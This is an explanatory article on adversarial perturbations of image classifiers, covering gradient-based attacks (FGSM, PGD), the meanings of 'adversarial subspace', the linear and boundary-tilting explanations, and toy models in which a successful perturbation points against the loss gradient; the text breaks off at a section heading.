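# Adversarial subspaces and the loss gradient: why a perturbation need not follow the gradient

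## Perturbations, gradients and what "subspace" means

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) get it wrong. In the usual demonstration, an altered photograph looks unchanged to a person, but an image classifier that had labelled the original correctly now labels it an ostrich. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They studied neural networks, which are layered classifiers whose internal settings come from training on labelled examples, and built adversarial examples for every network and every image they tried.

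A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, so the alteration is also a list of numbers, or a vector, with a length and a direction. This vector is the adversarial perturbation, and its direction matters far more than its length. One of the 2013 tests used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in which each image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy on its own training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors.

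So some directions are special, and most methods for finding them follow the gradient of the network's loss. But even for the simplest models, the perturbation need not be the gradient or close to it.

### Scores, loss, gradient, boundary

A digit classifier takes the pixel list x and computes ten scores, one per digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest score. The probability of each digit is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all ten exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. With two classes and scores of 2 (correct) and 0 (wrong), the correct class has probability 0.88 and the loss is 0.13; if the scores tie, the loss is 0.69. Training changes the network's settings to lower this loss, while an attacker changes only the pixels, to raise it.

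The loss gradient g has one entry per pixel: the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value goes up and the others stay put. For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by roughly the inner product g·δ, which is what you get by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

Dividing g·δ by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle (orthogonal), and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In 784 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 or −0.04 with any given vector, with either sign equally likely. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the weakness of random noise to its expected inner product with any fixed vector being zero.

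The attacker wants a wrong answer, and the loss is only a proxy for that. Suppose the correct digit has probability 0.40 and the other nine share the rest equally, so the answer is right and the loss is 0.92. If the correct digit instead has probability 0.45 and one rival has 0.50, the answer is wrong even though the loss is lower, at 0.80. This cannot happen with two classes, because the answer is then wrong exactly when the loss exceeds 0.69.

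The decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie, separates right answers from wrong ones. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, write it as the set where f_i − f_j = 0, with i the correct class and j a wrong one. The shortest straight path from x to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) treats the smallest successful perturbation as a good estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

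Both the loss and the boundary can be curved. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how the gradient changes as the input moves. Including it makes the estimated change in loss g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ. Replacing δ with −δ changes the sign of the first term but leaves the second the same. If the second term is positive and large enough, the loss rises even when g·δ is negative.

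Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. The scores of such a network are exactly linear within each of many small pieces of input space and bend only where the pieces meet. Paiton and colleagues call curvature positive when the boundary bows towards x and negative when it bows away.

### The best step depends on how size is measured

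The perturbation must be limited in size, because an unlimited one could replace an image of a 3 with an image of a 7. The limit, or budget, is a number ε that the perturbation's norm (its size, on some chosen measure) must not exceed. The p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of the entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. With p = 2 this is Euclidean length, with p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute values, and as p grows without bound it approaches the largest absolute value of any entry, called the max norm.

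Goodfellow and colleagues justified the max norm by noting that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the range, and that a classifier should not react to changes the format cannot record. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took a more general approach. They first fixed a set of allowed perturbations, ideally those that leave the image looking the same, and then looked for the highest loss within that set. Szegedy and colleagues had instead looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a given wrong label.

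Suppose a network takes four pixels as input and its loss gradient is g = (4, 2, 2, 1), which has Euclidean length 5. If we treat the loss as linear, which perturbation δ raises it most for a given budget?

| Size measured by | Best step | Rise in the linearised loss | Cosine with g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | ε × (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 5ε | 1 |
| Max norm | ε × (1, 1, 1, 1) | 9ε | 0.9 |
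| 1-norm | ε × (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4ε | 0.8 |

Under the Euclidean norm, the best step is the gradient itself, rescaled. Under the max norm, each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the best step changes every pixel by the full ε, and only the signs of the gradient matter. Under the 1-norm, the sizes of the changes can add up to at most ε, so the best step puts the whole change on the pixel with the steepest slope. The same step is best if the attacker may change only one pixel. The rises in the third column can't be used to rank the attacks, because ε limits a different norm in each row. For example, the max-norm step has Euclidean length 2ε.

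*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) gives the general recipe for a p-norm budget. It raises the absolute value of each gradient entry to the power q − 1, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, restores the sign, and rescales the result to the budget. With p = 4, the step in the example has a cosine of about 0.96 with the gradient, which is between the values for the Euclidean step and the sign step. The rises 5, 9 and 4 are norms of g, each dual to the norm that limits the step. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) defines the dual of a norm as the largest inner product between a given vector and any vector of size at most 1 in that norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the 1-norm and the max norm are dual to each other.

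In larger networks, the angle between the gradient and the best step can be large. If the gradient has many entries that follow a bell curve around zero, its cosine with the sign step is about 0.80. If nearly all of the gradient is in one of 784 pixels, the cosine drops to about 0.04, no better than for a typical random direction, yet the sign step is still the best one under the max norm. The best step never points against the gradient under any norm, because if g·δ were negative, −δ would be the same size and a better step.

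### Two ways to follow the gradient

The max-norm row of the table is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient once, at the unperturbed input, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its sign:

x + ε sign(g)

For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, this is exactly the most damaging perturbation that the max-norm limit allows. For a neural network, it is guaranteed to be the most damaging only under the linear approximation at x.

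Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in small steps. In the version that Mądry and colleagues used, it starts from a random point within the allowed set, takes a short step along the sign of the gradient there, returns to the nearest allowed point if the step has left the set, computes the gradient afresh, and goes on. Under the max norm the return is simple: cut any pixel change larger than ε back to ε. (The name says descent although the loss climbs, because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

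In a two-class linear model, the signs of the gradient are the same at every point, so PGD, given enough steps, ends where FGSM does. In a nonlinear model it can end somewhere else, because each step follows the gradient at the current point and the sum of the steps need not follow the gradient at x.

### Four meanings of "subspace"

A perturbation can also stray from the gradient because it doesn't have to be optimal to succeed. Take a two-class linear model in which the correct class leads by 3 and a perturbation δ cuts the lead by w·δ, with w = (4, 2, 2, 1). The loss gradient points in the same direction as w, and δ succeeds exactly when w·δ exceeds 3. The perturbation (0, 1, 1, 0) cuts the lead by 4, so it succeeds, although its cosine with the gradient is only 0.57. The perturbation (1, −1, 1, 0) also cuts the lead by 4, even though it moves the second pixel in the wrong direction and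 has a cosine of only 0.46.

Many perturbations succeed here. Researchers often call such a collection a subspace, but they use the word for at least four different things.

Goodfellow and colleagues describe a "1-D subspace" defined by the FGSM direction, meaning the line of all points x + tv for a fixed direction v and any number t. In the small model, let v be the gradient direction scaled to length 1. The lead shrinks by 5t, so only the part of the line where t exceeds 0.6 is adversarial.

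In the textbook sense, a **linear subspace** is a set of vectors closed under addition and under multiplication by any number, so it contains the negative of every vector in it. The perturbations (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) both succeed, and their span, the set of all their weighted sums, is a two-dimensional subspace. But that span also contains perturbations that fail: (−1, 0, 0, 0) raises the lead from 3 to 7, and (1, −1, −1, 0) leaves it at 3.

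Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, use "subspace" in its textbook sense. They choose a subspace at random, such as the one spanned by randomly selected pixels, and let PGD search only there. Not every point in the subspace needs to fool the model. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) also uses linear subspaces, and evaluates them by how much of the gradient's length remains after projection. For a linear classifier, the gradients at all inputs span a single line.

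A **cone** only has to be closed under multiplication by positive numbers. The widest cone that matters here is the half-space of all δ with w·δ > 0. The mixtures a(1, 0, 0, 0) + b(0, 1, 1, 0) with positive weights form a narrower cone, and each one succeeds when a + b exceeds 0.75. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) conjectures that the best adversarial perturbations lie in an "adversarial cone".

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li et al., 2018) defines an adversarial subspace as a connected region around an adversarial example where the model misclassifies every point in a similar way. Such a region can have any shape. It cannot contain the original input x if the model classifies x correctly, whereas every linear subspace of perturbations includes the zero perturbation, which leaves x unchanged.

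Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, describe one search for orthogonal perturbations within a region of input space where the network is linear, and conclude that any perturbation of full size in their span is adversarial too. This cannot be right in a two-class linear model, because the span includes the negative of every perturbation, and at most one of δ and −δ can succeed. The claim does hold for the cone, because mixtures with positive weights succeed. For the same model, directions sampled evenly from a linear subspace should succeed no more than half of the time. A higher rate means that the sampling left out the negatives or that the model is not a two-class linear one.

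The meaning of "dimension" changes with the meaning of "subspace". Ma and colleagues estimate dimension from how quickly the number of neighbouring data points grows with distance. In their illustration, the estimate is about 4.36 for an adversarial example and 1.53 for a normal one. These numbers describe how data lie around a point, not how many attack directions exist, so comparing them with a count of attack directions makes no sense.

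Counting independent directions can be misleading. A set of directions is independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. If a perturbation still succeeds after any small enough change, then slightly changing a different pixel each time gives 784 successful perturbations on MNIST, and barring a coincidence they are independent. By that standard, every such adversarial example has as many directions as pixels. The count is informative only if the directions must also be orthogonal, or at least well apart, and must stay within a perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues impose both conditions in their gradient aligned adversarial subspace (GAAS), a set of orthogonal perturbations with equal positive inner products with the gradient.

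In the strict sense, an adversarial subspace is the span of several independent adversarial directions at one input. How much of that span fools the model is an empirical question. This definition also leaves open whether a successful perturbation must have a positive inner product with the loss gradient, and how many independent directions succeed within a given budget. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 that a direction "need only have positive dot product" with the gradient if the step is large enough. Read strictly, this means that a positive inner product is sufficient, not that it is necessary, although in a two-class linear model it is both. Three years later, Mądry and colleagues reported adversarial perturbations whose inner product with the gradient was negative.

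## The 2014 experiments behind the linear view

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that their networks did well on ordinary test images, yet every image had an adversarial example close by. To explain this, they guessed that adversarial inputs are extremely improbable but dense, "much like the rational numbers". Tanay and Griffin turned the comparison into a classifier for numbers in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). It labels positive irrationals and negative rationals "positive", and all other numbers "negative". A number picked at random is irrational with probability 1, so a random test finds no errors. But every number has rationals arbitrarily close to it, and the classifier is wrong on all of them.

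To explain why trained networks have adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues could only point to the strong nonlinearity of deep networks. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the opposite, that the networks are too linear.

### Many small changes in one sum

Take a linear score w·x with n inputs. A perturbation η changes it by w·η. The best step under the max norm follows the signs of the weights, so each input adds ε times the absolute value of its weight. With m as the average of those absolute values, the total is

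ε|w₁| + ε|w₂| + … + ε|wₙ| = εmn

MIT lecture notes write this quantity as ε‖w‖₁, the perturbation budget times the 1-norm of the weights, and present the linear view as one hypothesis about deep networks.

Suppose an MNIST model has 784 weights of size 0.1, and ε, the limit on each pixel's change, is 0.25. The worst perturbation moves the score by 19.6. If the sign of each change is random instead, most of the terms cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.7. The limit on each pixel doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the worst-case change in the score grows in proportion to it. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography" because the model responds to a faint signal that matches its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger.

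Nothing so far concerns deep networks, but practitioners keep these close to linear because that makes them easier to train. Rectified linear units and maxout units (which output the largest of several linear functions) are piecewise linear, and practitioners tune the older sigmoid units to stay mostly in their near-linear range. If this near-linearity extends far enough around an image, a single FGSM step should fool the network, even though the step ignores curvature.

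### Error rates after one step

Goodfellow and colleagues ran this test on several models. The softmax model in the table computes ten linear scores and has no hidden layer. The RBF (radial basis function) network is the deliberately nonlinear model, and it produces confident outputs only near a stored centre. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Model and data | ε | Error rate after FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
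|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network, MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

They also trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s. It made 1.6% errors on clean digits and 99% after the step.

The maxout network's high error rate is good evidence that its gradient at the clean image is still a useful guide some distance away. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because a curved loss that keeps rising along the same line would give the same error rate. The RBF result fits the linear view, since the least linear model made the fewest errors and its confidence fell sharply from 60.6% on clean digits. But a shallow RBF network is also a much weaker model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of linearity from that of capacity. When Goodfellow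 and colleagues tried models with enough quadratic behaviour to resist the attack, those models also fitted their training data badly.

The MNIST perturbation budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range, about 64 times the 1/255 precision that motivated the max norm. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. Their photograph demonstration with the GoogLeNet network used an ε of only 0.007.

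Control experiments support the claim that direction is what matters. Training the maxout network on a mixture of clean and FGSM images reduced its error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence when it was wrong was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size made little difference. The error rate was 86.2% when each pixel moved by plus or minus ε, and 90.4% when the size of each change was also random.

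They also tested two rival explanations. The first was that each network has its own quirks, which would cancel out if the outputs of several networks were averaged. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples when the attack targeted all of them, and 87.9% when it targeted only one. The second was that networks fail because they never learn what real data look like. A generative model, trained to capture the distribution of the digits as well as to classify them, misclassified 97.5% of adversarial examples.

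### The trace along one line, in both directions

Error rates at a single ε can't show whether errors fill a solid region or are densely scattered. To find out, Goodfellow and colleagues took one image of a 4 and a maxout network without adversarial training, and plotted all ten class scores as ε ran from −15 to 15 along the FGSM direction. The scores were visibly piecewise linear, and each wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε. For this image, at least, the plot rules out errors scattered like the rationals among the real numbers, which would make the answer switch repeatedly between right and wrong all along the line.

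Negative values of ε move the image against the sign of the gradient. According to the plot's caption, correct answers occur only in a thin region around the data. Read literally, the caption implies that the network also misclassifies the 4 after a large enough step against the gradient.

In a two-class linear model, a step against the loss gradient cannot cause a misclassification, because it only widens the correct class's lead. With ten classes it can, even if the model is linear. The class whose score rises fastest in that direction eventually has the highest score, and it need not be the correct class.

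Still, the errors at the far ends of the plot may have little to do with adversarial examples. A step of 15 is sixty times the budget in the table, and it pushes pixels far outside their normal range. In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise to several models and counted any probability above 0.5 as an error. A maxout network erred on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%, and a softmax model erred on 59.8%. The RBF network made no errors. A network that confidently classifies noise as digits will probably also answer wrongly far out along almost any line, in either direction. The plot doesn't settle whether a *small* step against the gradient can succeed.

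### What section 8 of the paper claims

The sentence about positive dot products comes in section 8, where Goodfellow and colleagues explain why one adversarial example fools several models. They write that under the linear view, adversarial examples "occur in broad subspaces". On this view, a perturbation in any direction works if its dot product with the loss gradient is positive and ε is large enough. They cite the plot just described as a demonstration.

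So the claim depends on the linear view, and it sets no limit on ε. In a linear model with any number of classes, it is correct as a sufficient condition. A positive dot product means that at least one rival class gains steadily on the correct class along that direction, so the correct class is eventually overtaken. But "large enough" can mean very large. Half of all directions have a positive dot product, and their typical cosine with the gradient on MNIST is about 0.04. At that cosine, changing a two-class linear model's prediction takes a step about 25 times as long, in Euclidean length, as a step along the gradient itself. A realistic limit on ε therefore rules out nearly all of these directions.

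The plot is also too narrow to establish what the sentence claims, because it covers only the FGSM direction. Goodfellow and colleagues also mention that rotating an image by a small angle towards the gradient reliably produces adversarial examples, but that is another way to follow the gradient. They did not sample directions that merely have a positive dot product with the gradient and count how many produce adversarial examples. They derived the rule from the linear model, and testing it requires models simple enough to check by hand.

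### Do different models make the same mistake?

Goodfellow and colleagues also used the linear view to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. They hypothesised that networks trained by the usual methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training set. That classifier's weights stay about the same whichever sample of the data it is trained on, so the adversarial directions should too. If so, two models should misclassify the same adversarial examples and assign them the same wrong classes.

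Goodfellow et al. built adversarial examples against a deep maxout network, kept those that fooled it, and showed them to a softmax model and an RBF network. The softmax model gave the maxout network's wrong answer 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. These figures depend heavily on how often each model errs. Among examples that fooled both the maxout network and the model being compared with it, the softmax model gave the maxout network's answer 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

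Blind guessing among the nine wrong digits would give about 11% agreement, so 84.6% is high. Some of that agreement might have nothing to do with linearity. A 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, so any competent classifier that errs on a 4 is likely to prefer the 9. The RBF network is a useful check, and its 54.3% agreement is awkward for the linear view because it was supposed to be the nonlinear model. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that it also matched the softmax model's class 53.6% of the time, and concluded that it has a strong linear component. That may be true, but similarities between digits would produce the same number, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The gap between 84.6% and 54.3% is better evidence for the linear view. The paper concludes that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of the shared mistakes and that some remain unexplained. Later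 work on transfer looked for the shared directions themselves.

Transfer was also uneven. Examples made against the ordinary maxout network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while examples made against the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time.

### Slices in two dimensions

A line can't show how wide a region is. Warde-Farley and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, mapped two-dimensional slices of the input space instead. According to *DeepAdversaries* (2021), which adapts the method to galaxy images, the horizontal axis follows an adversarial direction and the vertical axis is at a right angle to it. Colours mark the class the network predicts, and the coloured patches gave these maps the name "church window plots".

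In his Berkeley lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow (2016) showed maps of adversarial cross-sections alongside maps of random ones. He said of the random ones, "Adversarial examples are not noise". The linear view predicts such a contrast. In a two-class linear model, moving along the random vertical axis of an adversarial slice hardly changes the score, so the boundary should cross the slice as a nearly vertical line, with every point beyond it misclassified. In a slice with two random axes, neither direction changes the score much, so the whole window should be classified correctly unless it is very large.

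*Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) reused the method with four random vertical directions for each adversarial one. Its ordinary networks gave wrong answers across whole regions of these slices, which is more evidence against isolated pockets. But a slice is a weak measure of dimension, because any region of errors with some thickness looks two-dimensional in cross-section, however few truly different directions lead into it. Tramèr and colleagues (2017) took "at least two-dimensional" as established and tried to find the actual number of dimensions.

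### The case against: a tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin accepted that linear classifiers can have adversarial examples. They denied that linearity is the reason.

They object that the εmn argument leaves out the score itself. The change w·η grows with n, but if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, w·x grows too, and the ratio between the two stays constant. They checked this with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide margin, on MNIST 3s and 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation and added a little noise to both versions. The error rate on clean digits was 2.7% at either size. To make the classifier get 99% of the digits wrong, they needed a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel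 in both cases, so having about fifty times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool.

I think this removes only part of the argument. In that experiment, w·x had to grow as fast as n, because interpolation more or less copies each pixel's contribution. In other data, the positive and negative contributions to w·x might largely cancel, so that the score grows more slowly than the attack does. Whether they cancel depends on the data and has to be measured. The gap between the worst perturbation and random noise does follow from dimension alone. For weights of equal size, it is a factor of √n, which is 28 for the small images and 200 for the large ones. So the sum explains why noise is harmless at a size where an attack succeeds, but it doesn't explain why the attack can be small compared with the differences between classes.

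Their next objection is a counterexample in which a linear model with 10,000 input pixels has no adversarial examples. In one class of 100 × 100 images, the left half is random noise and the right half is black; in the other class, the right half is white. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images from each class separates them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and near one on the right. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, shifting 5,000 pixels by about 0.5 each, which a person would see. If the attacker continues, the result is a genuine image of the other class.

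This refutes the paper's claim, read literally, that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces "is sufficient to cause adversarial examples". It is consistent with the weaker claim that a linear model *can* have them. It is also consistent with the positive-dot-product rule, because half of all directions in this toy problem still lead to the other class, though only after a long step.

Tanay and Griffin argue that the step is short because the data fill only a thin part of the input space, and a boundary can separate the classes well within that part while passing close to the data outside it. For example, suppose one class is at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), with no variation in the second coordinate. The score x₁ separates them, and each class is at distance 1 from the boundary. The score x₁ + 10x₂ separates them just as well, because x₂ is always zero in the data, but its boundary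 is only 0.1 away, and changing the second coordinate by 0.11 is enough to cross it.

They measured the tilt against the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its weight vector points from one average to the other. The deviation angle is the angle between this vector and the weight vector of the classifier under study. If the boundary passes midway between the two averages, the distance from either average to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the deviation angle, so it shrinks towards zero as the angle approaches 90 degrees. Tilting the boundary need not reduce accuracy. In one of their calculations, the variance of the data is a million times smaller in the tilting direction than in the other direction, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the data.

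KDnuggets' *Adversarial Examples, Explained* (2018) gives the same account and adds that, in two-class linear problems, the whole phenomenon lies in a single "tilting plane", however many inputs there are.

Overfitting can cause the tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their half-black and half-white images with pure noise, so no classifier could achieve an error rate below 2.5% on new data. An SVM with regularisation (a penalty that discourages fitting every training example) deviated by about 3 degrees. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted all the training images, including the noise, and deviated by 87 degrees. Its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like random noise. On real images of 3s and 7s, they tried seven levels of regularisation, and the deviation rose from about 4 degrees at the strongest to 83 at the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate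 level.

These results partly answer another of their own objections, that Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model on MNIST needed large, visible perturbations resembling an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas faint noise fooled GoogLeNet. Their own unregularised SVM is also linear, and faint noise fooled it too. Boundary tilting is better seen as an addition to the linear view than as a replacement. In the two-coordinate example, the tilt raises ‖w‖₁ from 1 to 11 while leaving each data point's score unchanged, so ε‖w‖₁ exceeds the score at a much smaller ε. Goodfellow and colleagues' formula gives how much a perturbation can change the score, and the tilt explains why that change is large compared with the score itself.

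Because of the tilt, the loss gradient also points in a different direction from the difference between the classes. In the same example, the cosine between the two is only 0.1. A perturbation along the class difference still works, but it has to be ten times as long as the shortest one.

Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same overfitting, but they did not test one and admitted that they did not know how to regularise deep networks properly. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied an L1 weight penalty to the first layer of a maxout network, a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network stuck above 5% training error, and smaller coefficients had no regularising benefit. Goodfellow's 2016 lecture lists weight decay and dropout, both standard regularisers, among failed defences. Even for linear models, Tanay and Griffin's remedy worked only on raw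 pixels. After PCA whitening, a common rescaling step, a regularised SVM with 1.5% test error had adversarial examples at a distance of around 10⁻¹⁸.

Goodfellow later co-authored an explanation that requires neither linearity nor a tilted decision boundary. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied a synthetic high-dimensional dataset and proved an upper bound on the average distance to a classifier's nearest error, given its error rate. The bound holds for every model, linear or not, and the networks trained in the study came close to it. On that dataset, even a classifier with a very low error rate has errors close to typical inputs. The bound does not determine the direction of the nearest error relative to the gradient.

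## Three small classifiers that test the positive-inner-product rule

How far the positive-inner-product rule holds depends on the number of classes and on whether the scores curve as the input changes. The three models below are toy examples with arbitrary numbers, not models from the literature.

### Two classes with linear scores

Let m be the correct class's lead at the unperturbed input x, and let w hold the rate at which each pixel reduces that lead. After a perturbation δ the lead is m − w·δ, and the cross-entropy loss is

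L(x + δ) = log(1 + e^−(m − w·δ))

The perturbation δ affects the loss only through the lead, and the loss rises exactly when the lead falls. The loss gradient at x is g = (1 − p)w, where p is the probability of the correct class. Since 1 − p is positive, g·δ and w·δ have the same sign.

Only a direction with a positive inner product reduces the lead, and it does so at a constant rate until the lead reaches zero. So the rule is necessary here, and sufficient once the step is long enough. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves this as a lemma for every p-norm with p at least 1. A perturbation δ succeeds if and only if w·δ has the right sign and |w·δ|, divided by the dual norm of w, exceeds the shortest distance from the input to the boundary.

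The model's confidence changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. With a lead of 3, 1 − p is 0.047, so the gradient is about a twentieth as long as w. With a lead of 10, it is far shorter. The same directions succeed in both cases. This no longer holds when there is a third class.

### What a size limit leaves over

Call the Euclidean distance to the boundary d. A direction whose cosine with the gradient is c reaches the boundary after a step of length d/c. On MNIST, the cosines of random directions form roughly a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√784, or about 0.036, which gives the share that fool a two-class linear model within a given limit:

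| Longest allowed step | Cosine needed | Random directions that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 2d | 0.5 | fewer than 1 in 10⁵⁰ |
| 5d | 0.2 | about 1 in 100 million |
| 10d | 0.1 | about 1 in 400 |
| 25d | 0.04 | about 1 in 8 |
| no limit | above 0 | 1 in 2 |

Among the directions that satisfy the rule, the median step needed is more than 40 times as long as the shortest. This explains how half of all directions can satisfy the rule while adversarial examples occupy what Tramèr and colleagues call "a negligible fraction of the entire input space".

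The other half of the directions lower the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this as one reason why training on noisy images helps so little. Random distortions that are more natural than pixel noise also rarely cause errors. In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) generated a million MNIST digits with small random shifts, rotations and similar changes, and three trained networks misclassified only about 2.2% of them.

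A low cosine with the gradient matters less under the max norm, because the sign step has a greater Euclidean length. Moving all 784 pixels by ε gives a length of 28ε. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) derives a minimum cosine of 1/√D for a gradient with D entries. Even at that minimum, the sign step raises the linearised loss as much as a Euclidean step of length ε along the gradient.

### Three classes with linear scores

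Now take an input with two entries, placed at x = 0, and a classifier with a correct class and two rivals, k and t. Rival k trails the correct class by 1 and rival t trails it by 3. A perturbation r = (r₁, r₂) changes their leads over the correct class to

k: −1 + r₁

t: −3 + r₂

At x the correct class has probability 0.705, k has 0.260 and t has 0.035, and the loss is 0.35. The loss gradient is (0.260, 0.035), whose components are the probabilities of the two rivals, k and t. With linear scores and any number of classes, the gradient is the sum over the rivals of pᵢ(wᵢ − w_y), where wᵢ holds the weights of rival i and w_y those of the correct class. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) derives the matching formula for an attack that aims at a chosen class. Each rival therefore contributes to the gradient in proportion to its current probability, regardless of how close its boundary is.

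The step r = (−1, 4) lowers the score of k by 1 and raises the score of t by 4. Its inner product with the gradient is −0.260 + 4 × 0.035, or about −0.12, so the linear approximation predicts that the loss will fall to 0.23. The loss actually rises to 1.35, and the model gives the wrong answer, because the score of t is now 1 higher than that of the correct class.

| Part of the step taken | Probability of k | Probability of t | Loss |
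|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 0.349 |
| 0.12 | 0.232 | 0.057 | 0.341 |
| 0.25 | 0.201 | 0.095 | 0.352 |
| 0.5 | 0.140 | 0.231 | 0.464 |
| 0.75 (t draws level) | 0.080 | 0.460 | 0.777 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.705 | 1.349 |

The slope of the loss along this line is four times t's probability, minus k's probability. At the start, k's probability is more than seven times t's, so the slope is negative. As t's probability rises and k's falls, the slope turns positive after about an eighth of the step, and the loss increases from there. The gradient at x gave t a small weight because t was unlikely at x, but t's probability at x is a poor guide to its probability four units away.

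A perturbation that has a positive inner product with the loss gradient still increases the loss, as in any linear model, but here a perturbation can also increase the loss without one. When the scores are linear, cross-entropy is convex along every straight line, so a slope that starts positive stays positive, while one that starts negative can turn positive farther along the line.

In this model, moving in a given direction never causes an error, however far you go, only if neither rival class gains on the correct class. This is true for a quarter of the directions in the plane. The other three quarters eventually lead to an error, but only half of all directions satisfy the rule. The gap widens with more classes. If ten classes have equally long weight vectors that point in independent random directions, the correct class's score rises fastest in about one direction in ten, and in the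 other nine some rival eventually overtakes it.

An obvious objection is that (−1, 4) is a long step. Its length is 4.1, while raising r₁ by slightly more than 1 is enough to change the model's output to k. Any successful perturbation with a negative inner product has a length of at least 3 here, so a size limit below 3 would exclude them all.

But that depends on the weights. Replace t's lead with

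t: −3 − 2.4r₁ + 3.2r₂

and leave k as it was. The probabilities at x don't change. Rival t still trails by 3, but its lead now changes by 4 for every unit of length in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). That puts the boundary with t at a distance of 0.75, closer than the boundary with k, which is still at 1. The loss gradient is now about (0.175, 0.112), and its inner product with (−0.6, 0.8) is −0.015. So the *shortest* successful perturbation points slightly against the gradient, with a cosine of −0.07.

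The best step for the linearised loss never points against the gradient, but the linearised loss doesn't determine which class the model predicts. In this second version, taking small steps and recomputing the gradient doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the perturbation can have a Euclidean length of at most 0.9. PGD that starts at x and follows the cross-entropy gradient first moves towards k. This makes k more probable and t less probable, so the gradient turns further towards k. PGD ends near (0.9, 0), where k still trails by 0.1, so the model still answers correctly, even though an adversarial example lies well within the limit on the other side.

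All the scores here are linear, yet competition between rival classes can still make the inner product negative. The negative inner products that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 therefore don't by themselves prove that their network's scores were curved.

### Aiming at one rival at a time

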